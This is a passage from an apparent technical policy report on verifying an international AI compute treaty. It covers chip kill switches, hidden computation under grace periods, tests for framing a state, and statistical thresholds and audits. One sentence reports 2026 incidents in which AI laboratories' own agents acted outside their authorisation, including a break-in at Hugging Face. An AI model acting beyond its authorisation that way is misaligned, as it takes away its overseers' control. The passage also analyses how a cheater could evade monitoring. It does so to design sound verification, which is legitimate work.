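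Under a fail-closed design, whoever issues the licences can switch off another state's computers. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would disable the chips permanently. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that finds a way around the lock on its own chips and then refuses to approve updates for everyone else's. A false alarm from a faulty sensor can also destroy an honest owner's chip, if the chip's casing is built to disable it permanently during an attack. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that a chip needs such a casing if it must obey limits in future, while a chip that only reports on its work needs a casing that shows signs of tampering.

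FlexHEG chips could fail open or fail closed, depending on the agreement. Under what Aarne and Petrie call a verification-based agreement, they fail open. An owner can stop reporting at any time, and the other states respond politically, possibly by leaving the agreement. Under a ruleset-based agreement, chips fail closed. Each software update expires after a fixed time, perhaps three months, and a chip without a new one locks down or falls back on a restrictive set of basic rules. A majority of the approving states could extend an old update, so that one state could not shut down all the others' chips.

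Aarne and Petrie think the verification-based version would probably be more stable, because a state that discovers cheating can respond at once without first unlocking its own chips. They would still use licences to counter the excuse that chips have gone missing. If a state reports a chip as lost, the authorisers can verifiably refuse to renew its licence, and an honest owner loses nothing. This seems the best use of a fail-closed mechanism, but it requires suitable hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips with built-in flexHEG components would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, measured from when a manufacturer starts work on them.

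*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight treaty proposals. Three include offline licences, four include kill switches, and two include neither. One requires the parties to power off any hardware they cannot verify and to keep checking that it stays off. This requirement would give much of the protection of a fail-closed chip without new circuits, but only where inspectors can reach the hardware.

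### How much computation a grace period can hide

With fail-open chips, the price of leniency is the work that silent chips could do before anyone asks about them. Suppose the treaty tolerates 250 newly silent chips a day and gives each one seven days. Up to 250 × 7 = 1,750 chips may then be silent at once, less than 0.2 per cent of the fleet. Each performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second, and a year has about 3.15×10^7 seconds, so a cheater who used the whole allowance could perform

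1,750 × 4×10^14 × 3.15×10^7 ≈ 2.2×10^25 operations a year.

That is close to the research group Epoch AI's estimate of about 2.1×10^25 operations for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Developers have since used far more computation for their largest models, so this loophole would not allow someone to train a leading model from scratch. It could still allow them to exceed a lower treaty limit, or to do forbidden additional training on an existing model.

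The calculation assumes that real faults use up none of the allowance. If 87 chips a day really failed, as the lower estimate from Meta's data implies, the cheater could silence only 163 more, and the hidden total would fall to 1.4×10^25. If 250 failed, the cheater could silence none. Only the prover knows its true failure rate, so a state with unusually reliable hardware could silence the most chips without exceeding the allowance.

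Another assumption is that the silent chips can work together. Training a large model requires fast connections between chips. Real failures are scattered, but a cheater could choose which chips to silence, taking whole servers at a time or moving the chips into one room. Each day, 250 chips would leave the project and 250 would join it. Training software can handle this by saving its progress and reloading it on other chips, as it already does after breakdowns. If each chip lost a day being moved in and another being moved out, the total would fall to about 1.6×10^25.

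Hidden computation rises in direct proportion to both the daily allowance and the length of the grace period:

| Rule | Chips silent at once | Operations a year |
|---|---|---|
| 250 a day, 30 days' grace | 7,500 | 9.5×10^25 |
| 250 a day, 7 days' grace | 1,750 | 2.2×10^25 |
| 250 a day, 2 days' grace | 500 | 6.3×10^24 |
| 250 a day, 1 day's grace | 250 | 3.2×10^24 |
| 12 a day, 7 days' grace | 86 | 1.1×10^24 |

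The last row reflects how rarely operators have to replace a chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, the example fleet would need 4,500 replacements a year, or about 12 a day, so most failures must end another way, such as with a restart. A treaty could allow an hour for restarts and reserve the seven days for chips that need replacing. The hour would add only about ten silent chips at any one time. The study did not count broken monitors or cables, which would need a separate allowance.

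### Checks while a chip is silent

Fisheries regulators face a similar problem when a vessel's satellite tracking unit fails at sea. European Union rules adopted in 2011 require the master to report the vessel's position by other means every four hours, and normally bar the vessel from leaving port again until the unit works. A 2015 Indian Ocean Tuna Commission resolution gives owners a month to repair or replace the unit, after which the vessel may not start a new trip without a working one. Regulators can enforce these duties without knowing why the unit failed or presuming that the crew is fishing illegally.

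A manual report comes from the person under suspicion, but it commits that person to an account that a patrol or a landing record may later contradict. A data centre operator could similarly declare what its chips were doing after they stopped reporting, and hand over hashes of the records. The operator might be allowed to finish the current job but not to start another. A month's grace would be far too long, as the table shows, because a data centre has technicians on site, whereas a vessel may be weeks from harbour.

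Physical presence checks would establish whether a chip that has stopped reporting is still where it should be. For export controls, Avellar and Grunewald propose that officials name chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby embassy or similar office. If a chip fails to arrive on time, an investigation follows. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Delivery would not show that the chip had been idle, since an owner could pull it out of a forbidden project in the same city and deliver it on time.

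Inspectors also have to verify that they are looking at the real chip. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men smuggled servers to China and deceived inspectors using non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend confirming a chip's identity by switching it on and having it sign a cryptographic message. A silent chip may be unable to do that, which would leave inspectors without their best test.

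Removing the chip limits its use directly. The operator disconnects it, both sides seal it, and it goes into a monitored store until someone repairs it or confirms that it is beyond repair. Aarne and Petrie would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction and have every device log when it was on or off, so that its owner must explain any gaps. If operators removed each silent chip within a day, at most 250 could do hidden work at once. But removing one chip may mean shutting down a server that holds eight, so 250 removals could interrupt up to 2,000 chips, or 0.2 per cent of the fleet. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a reserve of spare chips to reduce disruption from return requests, and the same reserve could replace chips under seal.

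A cap on the number of silent chips at each site would make them harder to combine. A site with 10,000 chips would have an average of 17.5 silent at once under the seven-day rule. A cap of 30 would leave room for ordinary variation, and 30 chips could perform only 3.8×10^23 operations a year. To build a larger cluster, a cheater would have to move chips between sites or connect them over long distances. Presence checks might reveal the moves, while long-distance connections would slow the work and could expose the traffic to network taps. The treaty would also need a national limit, because a hundred sites with 30 silent chips each would have 3,000 in total.

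A cut cable could stop all 10,000 chips at an honest site from reporting, putting the site over its cap within seconds. If the chips kept working unobserved for seven days, they could perform 2.4×10^24 operations, so an outage of that size calls for a check within hours. Electricity use could help show whether the chips were running, and Petrie and Aarne note that it is difficult to falsify without physical modifications. An H100 can draw about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them would use around 7 megawatts at full load, which a meter would easily detect. Thirty chips would use about 21 kilowatts, which could be indistinguishable from the site's normal fluctuations.

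## Tampering meant to frame a state

When a site fails a check or stops reporting, someone may have tampered with it to make its government look guilty. No AI treaty exists, so there are no real cases to study, and the closest evidence comes from computer security and nuclear inspections.

### Who would gain

A rival state that wanted to leave the treaty could use a false verdict as a pretext and present itself as the injured party. It might also raise a false alarm in order to spy, since every inquiry discloses something about the accused state's data centres. The rival has unusual access because, as the verifier, it supplies some of the devices on the prover's site and sends inspectors to visit them. To prevent theft of secrets, Cankaya suggests that the prover could insist on inspection teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch each other. This would also make it harder for one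 inspector to sabotage a device.

A third state might gain if the two leading AI powers stopped trusting each other. It has no official role at the site, so it would have to recruit someone there or tamper with equipment before delivery. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey of ways to check chips for tampering during design and manufacture. The survey concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Nobody can patch a flaw introduced at those stages once the chip is in use.

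Domestic opponents of the treaty, such as military officers or company executives who think the limits are a mistake, might hope that a scandal would end it. A commercial competitor might only want a rival's data centre closed for a few weeks while inspectors work. Either could bribe or plant a maintenance technician. Domestic opponents may also have passwords and the right to edit records, which would make them especially hard to detect. A foreign government could recruit the same people.

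Someone with a device's signing key might be able to frame a state without going to the site. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from commercial secure hardware, so a valid signature shows only that the sender had the key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a stolen key would let someone fake a chip's location. A framer could use one to make a declared chip appear to be in a secret data centre. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying chips by small physical differences instead of keys. In small-scale tests, they re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips. The method would help identify which chip responded, but not who ordered its work.

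### Three ways to frame a state

A framer could forge a verdict, make a real device fail, or run a forbidden workload on the state's own machines. With a forged verdict, the forbidden computation never happened. With an induced failure, the device correctly reports that a check failed, but the cause is sabotage. With a planted workload, the verdict is accurate, and the only mistake is to blame the state for it. If nobody has falsified the evidence, investigators should find different traces in each case:

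| Evidence | Forged verdict | Induced failure | Planted workload | Genuine violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent devices | Disagree | Others work normally | Agree | Agree |
| Prover's copy of outgoing messages | Lacks the verdict | Shows the failure or gap | Matches | Matches |
| Custody and access records | Possible contact with a key or device | Possible contact with the failed part | Possible intruder | Authorised staff |
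| Power and network traces | No forbidden work | No forbidden work | Forbidden work | Forbidden work |

Forging a verdict is easiest where a single device issues it, as in a flexHEG design, because one stolen key might be enough to forge one. With network taps, the prover's computer must agree before a verdict leaves the evaluation environment. The prover also sees every bit sent to the verifier, and Cankaya and colleagues note that both sides can record the arrival time at almost the same moment. A verdict that appears only in the verifier's archive would therefore be suspect.

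But the prover might have deleted its own copy. Cankaya suggests that the taps could sign running summaries of everything they have sent. Each summary depends on all the earlier messages, so removing a message would make the later summaries wrong. A third party with its own copy could settle many of the remaining disputes.

Nuclear arms control researchers worked on preventing forgery decades ago. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described a system developed at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory. Each party adds its own method of authentication, and the system links these methods so that each party needs to trust only its own. Data can be forged without detection only if all the parties collude, and an outside arbiter can confirm that the data are authentic. But Simmons assumed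 that the sensor worked and that any deception would involve altering its data. His system would therefore prevent a forged verdict but not an induced failure or a planted workload.

An induced failure helps the framer less than a forged verdict would, because a failed check does not establish that a forbidden job ran. Repeated failures could still exhaust the fault budget and lead to an investigation. Custody records are the best evidence of whether someone induced the failures. Cankaya assumes that physical security includes continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. If failures began after a maintenance visit and affected only the parts that one technician handled, sabotage would be a serious possibility, although a careless repair would leave the same pattern. Laboratory examination of the failed part might show which occurred.

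Power readings help if the failure covers a period when the chips were idle, because idle chips cannot have trained a forbidden model. They help much less at a busy site, where legal and forbidden work may draw similar amounts of electricity.

### Planted workloads

How easily someone could plant a violation depends on the treaty's rules. Suppose the treaty sets an illustrative limit of 10^24 operations per training run. An intruder who took over 100 chips at the example site could perform about 3.5×10^21 operations a day and would need roughly 290 days to exceed the limit. Using all 10,000 chips would take less than three days but would stop the site's legal work. In both cases the operator would probably notice the missing capacity.

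Framing a state is easier under a ban on particular uses, because a single forbidden request could break the ban. Cankaya's examples of possible rules include a blacklist of uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. The framer would still need the verifier to find the request. If the verifier checks one workload in a thousand at random, the framer has to plant about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance that at least one is checked, so an anonymous tip naming the right records would be quicker.

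A verifier that planted the request could ask to see that record. A challenge that selects the only forbidden workload among millions should therefore raise questions about how the verifier knew where to look, though it may have had legitimate intelligence. Having both sides jointly select records at random would prevent such targeting in routine audits. The network device that Cankaya and colleagues describe includes a method for making joint random choices, called the coin-flip protocol. Each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the device uses the combined result, which neither side can steer. In their design, the numbers overwrite parts of network messages that could carry hidden signals, but the same method could choose which records to audit.

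In Cankaya's design, the traffic the prover keeps for audits includes remote logins and file transfers, so an order from outside should leave a record of when it arrived and possibly which account sent it. Investigators can also check whether anyone collected the output. If nobody did, a frame-up would be more plausible, because a violator wants to use the output and a framer only needs it to be found. But a real violator caught early might not have collected it either.

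The 2026 incidents in which AI laboratories' own agents acted outside their authorization, including the break-in at Hugging Face, show that the culprit may be an AI agent rather than a state or a saboteur.

### What an insider could falsify

Agreement between independent devices is strong evidence only if no one person can reach them all. Cankaya recommends at least three computers in the evaluation environment, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, with different hardware, software and suppliers. If a framer has a 10 per cent chance of corrupting each computer, and the attempts are independent, the chance of corrupting all three is 0.1 per cent. If the framer also has a 5 per cent chance of recruiting someone with access to all three, the chance of corrupting them all rises to about 5.1 per cent, nearly all of it due to that one person.

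An insider on the prover's staff could delete the state's copy of the outgoing messages, but could not change the copies held by the verifier and any third party. Access records are more vulnerable. The insider might borrow a colleague's credentials, or edit a login record before anyone has committed to its contents. Guards from both sides and duplicate camera recordings would make this harder. Someone could also alter a power meter inside the building, so investigators should compare its readings with those from the electricity supplier or a sensor the verifier installed.

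An insider who planted a workload would not need to falsify the power readings or the network traffic, because the workload really ran. The only false record would be the one showing who ordered it. Technical evidence is weakest on that question, so investigators would have to rely most on what people tell them.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people or intelligence agencies instead of hardware: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A large training run needs many staff, so if a state is framed for one, some of its staff might testify that they had never heard of it. But a framer could supply a false whistleblower, and other states cannot easily check intelligence that one government has collected in secret.

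### The forged clue in Olympic Destroyer

Investigators have exposed a frame-up that relied on planted technical evidence. On 9 February 2018, malware later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It shut down the official website and the stadium's Wi-Fi, and some spectators could not print tickets. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found apparent proof against North Korea, already an obvious suspect. Programs often contain a hidden record of the software tools used to build them, and the record in part of this malware exactly matched one from an earlier program by Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea.

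But the record did not match the program that contained it, which was built with newer tools. In March 2018, Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had copied the record to mislead investigators. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in a case that included this attack. Russia has denied responsibility.

The forgery failed because the attackers had copied one feature of the North Korean program without making the rest consistent with it. Treaty investigators could check a seemingly decisive record against details that a forger would be less likely to think of, such as the rounding pattern of the chip that supposedly did the work. A more careful forger might pass that test. Kaspersky also had the malware to study, whereas a treaty body might have only hashes until the prover agreed to produce the records. Discrediting this clue against North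 Korea took a month, but publicly charging the alleged culprits took 32 months. If a treaty required a framed state to identify the framer before it could be cleared, the state could remain under suspicion for years.

### Uranium particles in Iran

Genuine physical evidence can also incriminate a state for something it did not do, even when no one is framing it. In June 2003, the IAEA told Iran that samples from its enrichment plant at Natanz indicated the presence of highly enriched uranium (IAEA 2003). Inspectors also found particles at the Kalaye Electric Company near Tehran that did not match any material Iran had declared, according to Dawn's *HEU traces found in Iran*. Iran blamed contaminated equipment from abroad. An IAEA spokesperson told RFE/RL that the traces could mean either that Iran had enriched uranium or that its explanation was true.

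The agency's governing board called on Iran to help resolve the contamination question urgently (IAEA, 2004). But Iran could not settle the matter alone, because the best evidence was in Pakistan, the source of some of the equipment. Pakistan sent centrifuge parts to Vienna so that the agency could compare the microscopic traces on them with those from Iran, according to Dawn. In August 2005, 26 months after Iran had received the results from Natanz, a diplomat said that the tests supported Iran's account of the highly enriched particles (Associated Press, *Tests Support Iran's Claims on Uranium*, 2005). Early the next year, the agency was still investigating the origin of some particles (IAEA, 2006).

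The tests did not clear Iran's nuclear programme as a whole. The IAEA had reported in November 2003 that Iran had repeatedly failed to meet its safeguards obligations, including by not declaring nuclear material and activities. A state can have an honest explanation for one piece of evidence and still be in breach elsewhere. If a treaty body accepts proof that one chip was tampered with, it should therefore withdraw the finding about that chip and continue any inquiry supported by separate evidence.

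### Karaj and the claim of tampering

A guilty state can easily claim that someone framed it if nobody asks for details. The dispute over the IAEA's cameras at the Karaj centrifuge workshop shows how an allegation against monitoring equipment, true or not, can delay inspectors. Iran suggested that a foreign power had hacked the cameras to help carry out the attack of 23 June 2021, which it blamed on Israel. It did not claim that the cameras had produced false evidence of a violation.

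Iran had sole custody of the cameras for more than ten weeks after the attack. When inspectors saw them on 4 September, the destroyed camera's recording unit and data storage were missing, and a second camera had severe damage, according to Bloomberg (2021). In a letter of 28 October, Iran wrote that its authorities were "investigating whether the terrorists have used the Agency cameras to launch an attack", and it asked the IAEA to waive the cameras' legal immunity. Meanwhile, it refused to let inspectors install replacements. *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* (Davenport, 2021) describes reports that the workshop had made parts for about 170 centrifuges since August. The reports contained no evidence that Iran had diverted any of the parts to secret work, but without cameras the IAEA could not verify that none had been diverted.

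The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) rejects Iran's suggestion, citing the agency's custody of the cameras. They were a commercial model that the agency had checked on delivery and tracked from then on. That makes tampering before installation less likely, but the agency was vouching for its own equipment, and its checks could have missed a flaw in the design. The agency declined to waive immunity but offered to let Iranian officials examine the cameras in the presence of inspectors. Both sides sealed the three remaining cameras and what was left of the fourth.

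Under a December agreement, the agency would show Iranian security and judicial officials a sample camera and technical information, again with inspectors present, according to the IAEA (2021). Examining a sample could reveal a weakness in the design but not whether someone had tampered with a particular camera at Karaj. Masterson's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* (2022) reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, called it absurd to suggest that the cameras had played a part in sabotage. Iran's atomic energy organisation insisted that the attack had destroyed the missing records. An Iranian official also disputed Grossi's account of them, according to Tasnim's *Official Rejects IAEA’s Account of Camera Memory at Iran’s Nuclear Site*. Iran International's *IAEA Has Doubts That Iran Surveillance Camera's Footage Vanished* (2021) noted that the agreement left the question of the missing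 footage open.

The sealing and joint examination at Karaj were sensible but came too late. An AI treaty could require both sides to seal a suspect device within hours of an allegation. This would do little harm to an honest state, which would want to preserve the evidence of tampering. If the verifier could also replace the device at once, a guilty state would not gain time without monitoring, the main practical benefit of claiming it was framed.

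### Who should prove a frame-up

A treaty could let a noncompliant verdict stand unless the accused state proves tampering, or it could count the verdict only if the verifier rules tampering out. Suppose that, of 100 disputes, 80 concern real violations and 20 are frame-ups. If framed states can prove tampering in 60 per cent of cases and guilty states can fabricate convincing proof in 10 per cent, then under the first rule eight framed states would be wrongly found in breach and eight guilty ones would be cleared.

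The second rule puts the burden of proof on the verifier. If it can rule out tampering in half of the real violations, but also does so by mistake in a tenth of the frame-ups, only two framed states would face a wrong finding, but 40 guilty ones would escape. Neither rule, then, deals well with both frame-ups and violations. These percentages are invented, and the choice of rule would also change how many people tried each kind of deception. Framers would have more reason to act under the first rule, and violators under the second.

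A better approach is to make each side account for what it controls. The verifier would have to show where its devices came from, who had handled them and how it chose the records to audit. The prover would have to produce its copy of the outgoing messages, its access records and the disputed workload, and to state which device it suspects and when the tampering occurred. A vague allegation would not suspend the inquiry. The treaty would also have to state that withholding such evidence without a good reason counts against the party withholding it, because the International Court of Justice drew no such conclusion in the Corfu Channel case when Britain refused to produce naval orders. This division of the burden protects a framed state if the tampering happened in the verifier's equipment, and it exposes a guilty state if its story does not fit the records.

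It does not solve the case of a skilled insider who plants a workload at the prover's own site. In that case, all the devices agree, the messages match, and the access records point to authorised staff. A guilty government could arrange the same evidence and blame a rogue employee, and no rule on the burden of proof could then tell the two cases apart.

The treaty could instead hold a state responsible for a lesser breach that the undisputed facts establish. The Court held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about the mines, although it did not find that Albania had laid them. The treaty could similarly make a state responsible for securing its data centres, and require it to delete whatever a forbidden workload produced even if nobody could establish who had ordered the workload. Deletion would deprive a violator of what it had cheated to obtain, but would do almost no harm to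 a framed state, which never wanted the output.

Even a modest penalty of this kind can restore deterrence. In the earlier example, cheating paid because only one flag in ten led to a correct finding, which cut the expected penalty to 0.9 times the gain. If the violators behind the other nine flags passed as victims but each lost something equal to the gain, the expected penalty would be

0.9 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.71

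times the gain, and cheating would no longer pay. This works only if deletion reaches every copy. A government that had already moved a forbidden model to another site could delete the original, accept the lesser finding and keep what it had gained.

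## How many false alarms a treaty can bear

A treaty body can neither investigate every flag nor excuse most of them, so it needs a threshold for opening an investigation. In this section, an "alarm" means that a site's flags have crossed that threshold.

### Two kinds of error

A threshold can trigger an alarm about a compliant state, with false-alarm probability α, or miss a real violation, with probability β. The detection probability is 1 − β. For a given amount of evidence, lowering α usually raises β, and vice versa.

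Consider the flagged site, where 10,000 chips have an average of 2.5 GPU and memory failures a day. If each failure produces one flag, and failures occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of exactly x flags in a day follows the Poisson distribution:

P(x) = λ^x × e^(−λ) / x!,

where λ is the average. Suppose that a violation adds five flags a day, perhaps because the operator is secretly disconnecting chips to use them elsewhere. The average rises to 7.5. The table shows what different thresholds would do, both at this site and in a fleet of 100 such sites.

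| Flags in a day that raise an alarm | False alarms, one site | False alarms, 100 sites | Detection probability per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 15 a year | 1,500 a year | 76% |
| 8 or more | 1.6 a year | 155 a year | 48% |
| 10 or more | 1 in 10 years | 10 a year | 22% |
| 11 or more | 1 in 44 years | 2.2 a year | 14% |
| 12 or more | 1 in 220 years | 1 in 2 years | 8% |
| 15 or more | 1 in 40,000 years | 1 in 400 years | 1% |

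No other rule based on the same daily count would do better. In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, for any chosen α, the test with the highest detection probability uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if there is a violation divided by its probability if there is none. For x flags in a day, the ratio is 3^x × e^(−5). It increases with every additional flag, so the best test is a threshold on the count. Eight flags in a day are about 44 times as likely with the violation as without it.

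The mathematics does not determine which row to choose. The IAEA has faced the same choice in nuclear inspections, where measurement errors can make material appear to be missing. The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary (IAEA 2022) explains that planners generally set α to a small value, such as 1 per cent, to limit the false anomalies they must investigate. The 2001 edition gives 5 per cent or less. For the probability of detection, the 2022 edition lists low, medium and high levels of 20, 50 and 90 per cent.

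The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that an advisory group proposed the original values in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning, not as requirements. An AI treaty could not simply copy them, because the number of false alarms depends on how often the verifier runs the test. With α at 1 per cent, testing each of 100 sites once a year would produce an average of one false alarm a year, while testing them daily would produce 365.

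### Why most alarms are innocent

When violations are rare, most alarms can be false even if the test's false-alarm probability (α) is only 1 per cent. Suppose that a treaty body tests each site once a month, that α is 1 per cent, that the test detects 90 per cent of violations, and that one site in 1,000 is in violation in any month. Of 100,000 monthly tests, 100 are of sites in violation, and 90 of these raise an alarm. The other 99,900 are of compliant sites, and 999 of these raise an alarm. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are genuine, so an alarm alone makes the accused state 8.3 per cent likely to be guilty, not 99 per cent.

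Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

odds of a violation after an alarm = odds before it × (1 − β) / α.

With these numbers, an alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by 90, from 1:999 to about 1:11. If violations were ten times rarer, fewer than 1 per cent of alarms would be genuine. Officials will therefore have good reason to doubt alarms under a treaty that deters cheating well.

If a second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's, an alarm on both raises the probability of a violation to 89 per cent. But if the same faulty update causes both alarms, the second adds almost no evidence. Two different kinds of evidence, such as a failed replay and an unexplained rise in electricity use, are therefore more useful than the same check done twice.

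### When faults are not independent

A threshold of 15 flags a day seems to solve the problem of random faults. The site averages 2.5 flags a day, so its chance of reaching 15 on any given day is about 7 in 100 million. Even with 100 such sites, a treaty body would expect one false alarm in 400 years.

That result depends on the faults being independent. If a defective update disables a large part of the site once every two years, the chance of an innocent alarm on any given day is about 1 in 730, almost 20,000 times the calculated chance. An alarm at 15 flags would rule out the usual random faults almost completely, but it could not distinguish a common-mode fault like this one from a violation.

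A gradual change in the fault rate causes a similar problem, and at one real cluster the rate varied sevenfold. If the site's rate tripled from 2.5 to 7.5 a day because a batch of chips was ageing badly, the counts would look the same as those of the violation in the table, and no threshold on the number of flags could separate the two. At seven times the usual rate, the site would have 15 or more flags on three days out of four.

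A treaty could set the threshold relative to recent experience, so that it rises when hardware gets worse. But a prover could then exaggerate its failures in the treaty's first months and use the higher allowance later. Comparing similar chips in different countries would make this harder, but it would require states to share failure rates that they may consider secret. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, patterns of outages can reveal how reliable a country's computing base is.

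### Small violations over a long time

A patient cheater would try to stay below the daily threshold. Suppose the operator secretly removes two chips a day and returns each after seven days, before its grace period ends. The average rises from 2.5 flags a day to 4.5, and the site would reach 15 flags only about once in 37 years. The 14 chips available for hidden work at any time could perform 1.8×10^23 operations a year. That is little, but 100 sites doing the same could perform 1.8×10^25.

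Adding up the flags over a longer period makes this pattern visible. In 30 days, the honest site expects 75 flags and the cheating site 135. If the treaty sets the monthly threshold at 105, an honest site will cross it by chance about once in 130 years, while the cheater has a 99.7 per cent chance of crossing it in the first month. The excess grows in proportion to the number of days, n, but random variation grows only with its square root. Measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of random variation, an excess of δ flags a day reaches

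δn / √(λn) = δ × √(n/λ).

Halving the excess therefore makes detection take four times as long. A cheater that added only half a flag a day would have about a 7 per cent chance of crossing the monthly threshold. An honest site would average about 912 flags a year. An annual threshold of 1,010 would detect the cheater more than 99 per cent of the time, but the verifier would have to wait a year.

With a sequential test, the verifier doesn't have to wait for the end of a fixed period. A widely used version is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which keeps a running score. Each day, the verifier adds the number of flags, subtracts a reference value, here 3.4, and resets the score to zero if it would go negative. At an honest site, the score tends to fall by 0.9 a day and stays near zero. At a cheating site with two additional flags a day, it tends to rise by 1.1 a day. If the alarm is set at a score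 of 15, the verifier would detect the cheating after about two weeks on average, while an honest site would average at least 18 years between false alarms.

The verifier can make these false alarms 100 times rarer by raising the alarm level, but this adds about a week of delay. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) shows that the average times to an alarm under legal and under illegal behaviour are enough to judge such tests when inspections continue indefinitely and both sides give less weight to distant gains and losses.

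Combining flag counts across sites also helps the verifier catch a state that spreads its cheating thinly. If cheating added only half a flag a day at each of 100 sites, each site would look normal for months, but the national total would rise from 250 a day to 300. Within a week, the excess would be more than eight standard deviations.

Nuclear inspectors use cumulative tests for much the same reason. At a plant that handles nuclear material in bulk, the measured inventory rarely matches the accounts, and the difference is called material unaccounted for. The IAEA's glossary describes how a state could remove material and hope that measurement uncertainty hides the loss. The agency therefore examines trends and cumulative totals as well as each period's difference. It also watches for false entries for discarded or lost material, which a state could use to make the difference look normal.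 A data centre operator could similarly report working chips as scrapped, so a verifier should count confirmed disposals separately.

Cumulative tests are very sensitive to a wrong baseline, because it is a systematic error (see glossary) and, unlike random error, does not average out over repeated measurements. If an honest site's true failure rate were 3.0 a day instead of the assumed 2.5, the annual test would almost certainly flag it for a violation. That 20 per cent error is far smaller than the variation seen in real clusters. Long tests therefore need frequent, jointly checked estimates of the normal fault rate. Even then, a small enough violation will look like a small error in the estimate.

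### What 300 clean checks establish

Flag thresholds apply to events that come to the verifier's attention, while random audits check for violations in workloads that have raised no suspicion. In an appendix, Cankaya calculates how much a verifier can conclude when it finds no violations in a random sample.

Suppose a fraction p of workloads is forbidden and every check identifies a forbidden workload correctly. Each random check then misses with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n checks find at least one is

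P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

To rule out a given share with 95 per cent confidence, the verifier needs the probability of missing everything to be no more than 5 per cent. For 300 checks, the limiting case is

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099.

If more than about 1 per cent of workloads were forbidden, 300 checks would all come back clean less than 5 per cent of the time. In general, n clean checks rule out a forbidden share above about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, so 3,000 clean checks rule out a share above about 0.1 per cent. The total number of workloads hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of the total.

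Cankaya applies this to a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day. The verifier uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a computation was correct without revealing its contents. About 100 GPUs could produce 11,000 proofs a day for a medium-sized model. If all 11,000 were clean, the verifier could rule out that more than 0.028 per cent of requests were noncompliant, after checking only one request in 1.6 million.

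But a small share of a large fleet's computation can still be a large amount. In that example, 0.028 per cent is almost 5 million requests a day. The report's example fleet of a million chips performs about 1.3×10^28 operations a year. If all workloads were the same size, 300 clean checks spread over a year would not rule out 1.3×10^26 forbidden operations, which is six times Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4.

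The IAEA avoids this problem by starting from an amount that matters. It defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors work out the smallest number of items, D, that a state would have to falsify to obtain that amount. Out of N items, they then check

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)).

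If there are 1,000 items and a state must falsify at least ten to cheat, the high detection level of 90 per cent requires 206 checks, the medium level 67 and the low level 23.

An AI treaty would need an equivalent amount. Suppose the parties decide that a hidden training run of 10^25 operations would matter. That is about 0.08 per cent of the example fleet's annual work, so they would need about 2,900 random checks of equal-sized workloads for a 90 per cent chance of finding part of it, or about 280 for a 20 per cent chance. Cankaya leaves open what scale of evasion would be consequential, and the parties can't choose a sample size on technical grounds until they decide this.

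All of these calculations assume that checks never fail by mistake. Suppose instead that each check of an honest workload has a 1 per cent chance of failing. A fully compliant state would then have three failures on average in 300 checks, and only a 5 per cent chance of having none. The verifier would have to tolerate some failures, and the same number of checks would rule out less:

| Failure rate for honest workloads | Failures allowed in 300 checks | Compliant states that exceed this | Forbidden share ruled out at 95% confidence |
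|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | Above 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 4% | Above 1.5% |
| 1% | 6 | 3% | Above 2.9% |

Each row assumes that the audit has used its full allowance of failures, which is the least informative result that still passes. False alarms weaken a large audit more than a small one. With perfect checks, 10,000 clean results rule out a forbidden share above 0.03 per cent. If 1 per cent of honest checks fail, the verifier would expect 100 failures and might allow 117, but a result of 117 rules out only a share above about 0.37 per cent. The verifier would need roughly 100 times as many checks to make that limit ten times smaller.

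Even that assumes the parties know the failure rate precisely. If they know only that it lies between 0.9 and 1.1 per cent, a forbidden share of 0.2 per cent could go undetected however many workloads the verifier checks. Making checks more reliable may therefore help more than running more of them. It would also give a rigged computer fewer opportunities to leak secrets through deliberate faults.

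### The inspection game

A violator can choose its behaviour after learning the rules, so the parties cannot treat violations as random events. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) combines statistical testing with game theory to account for this. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses a version with false alarms.

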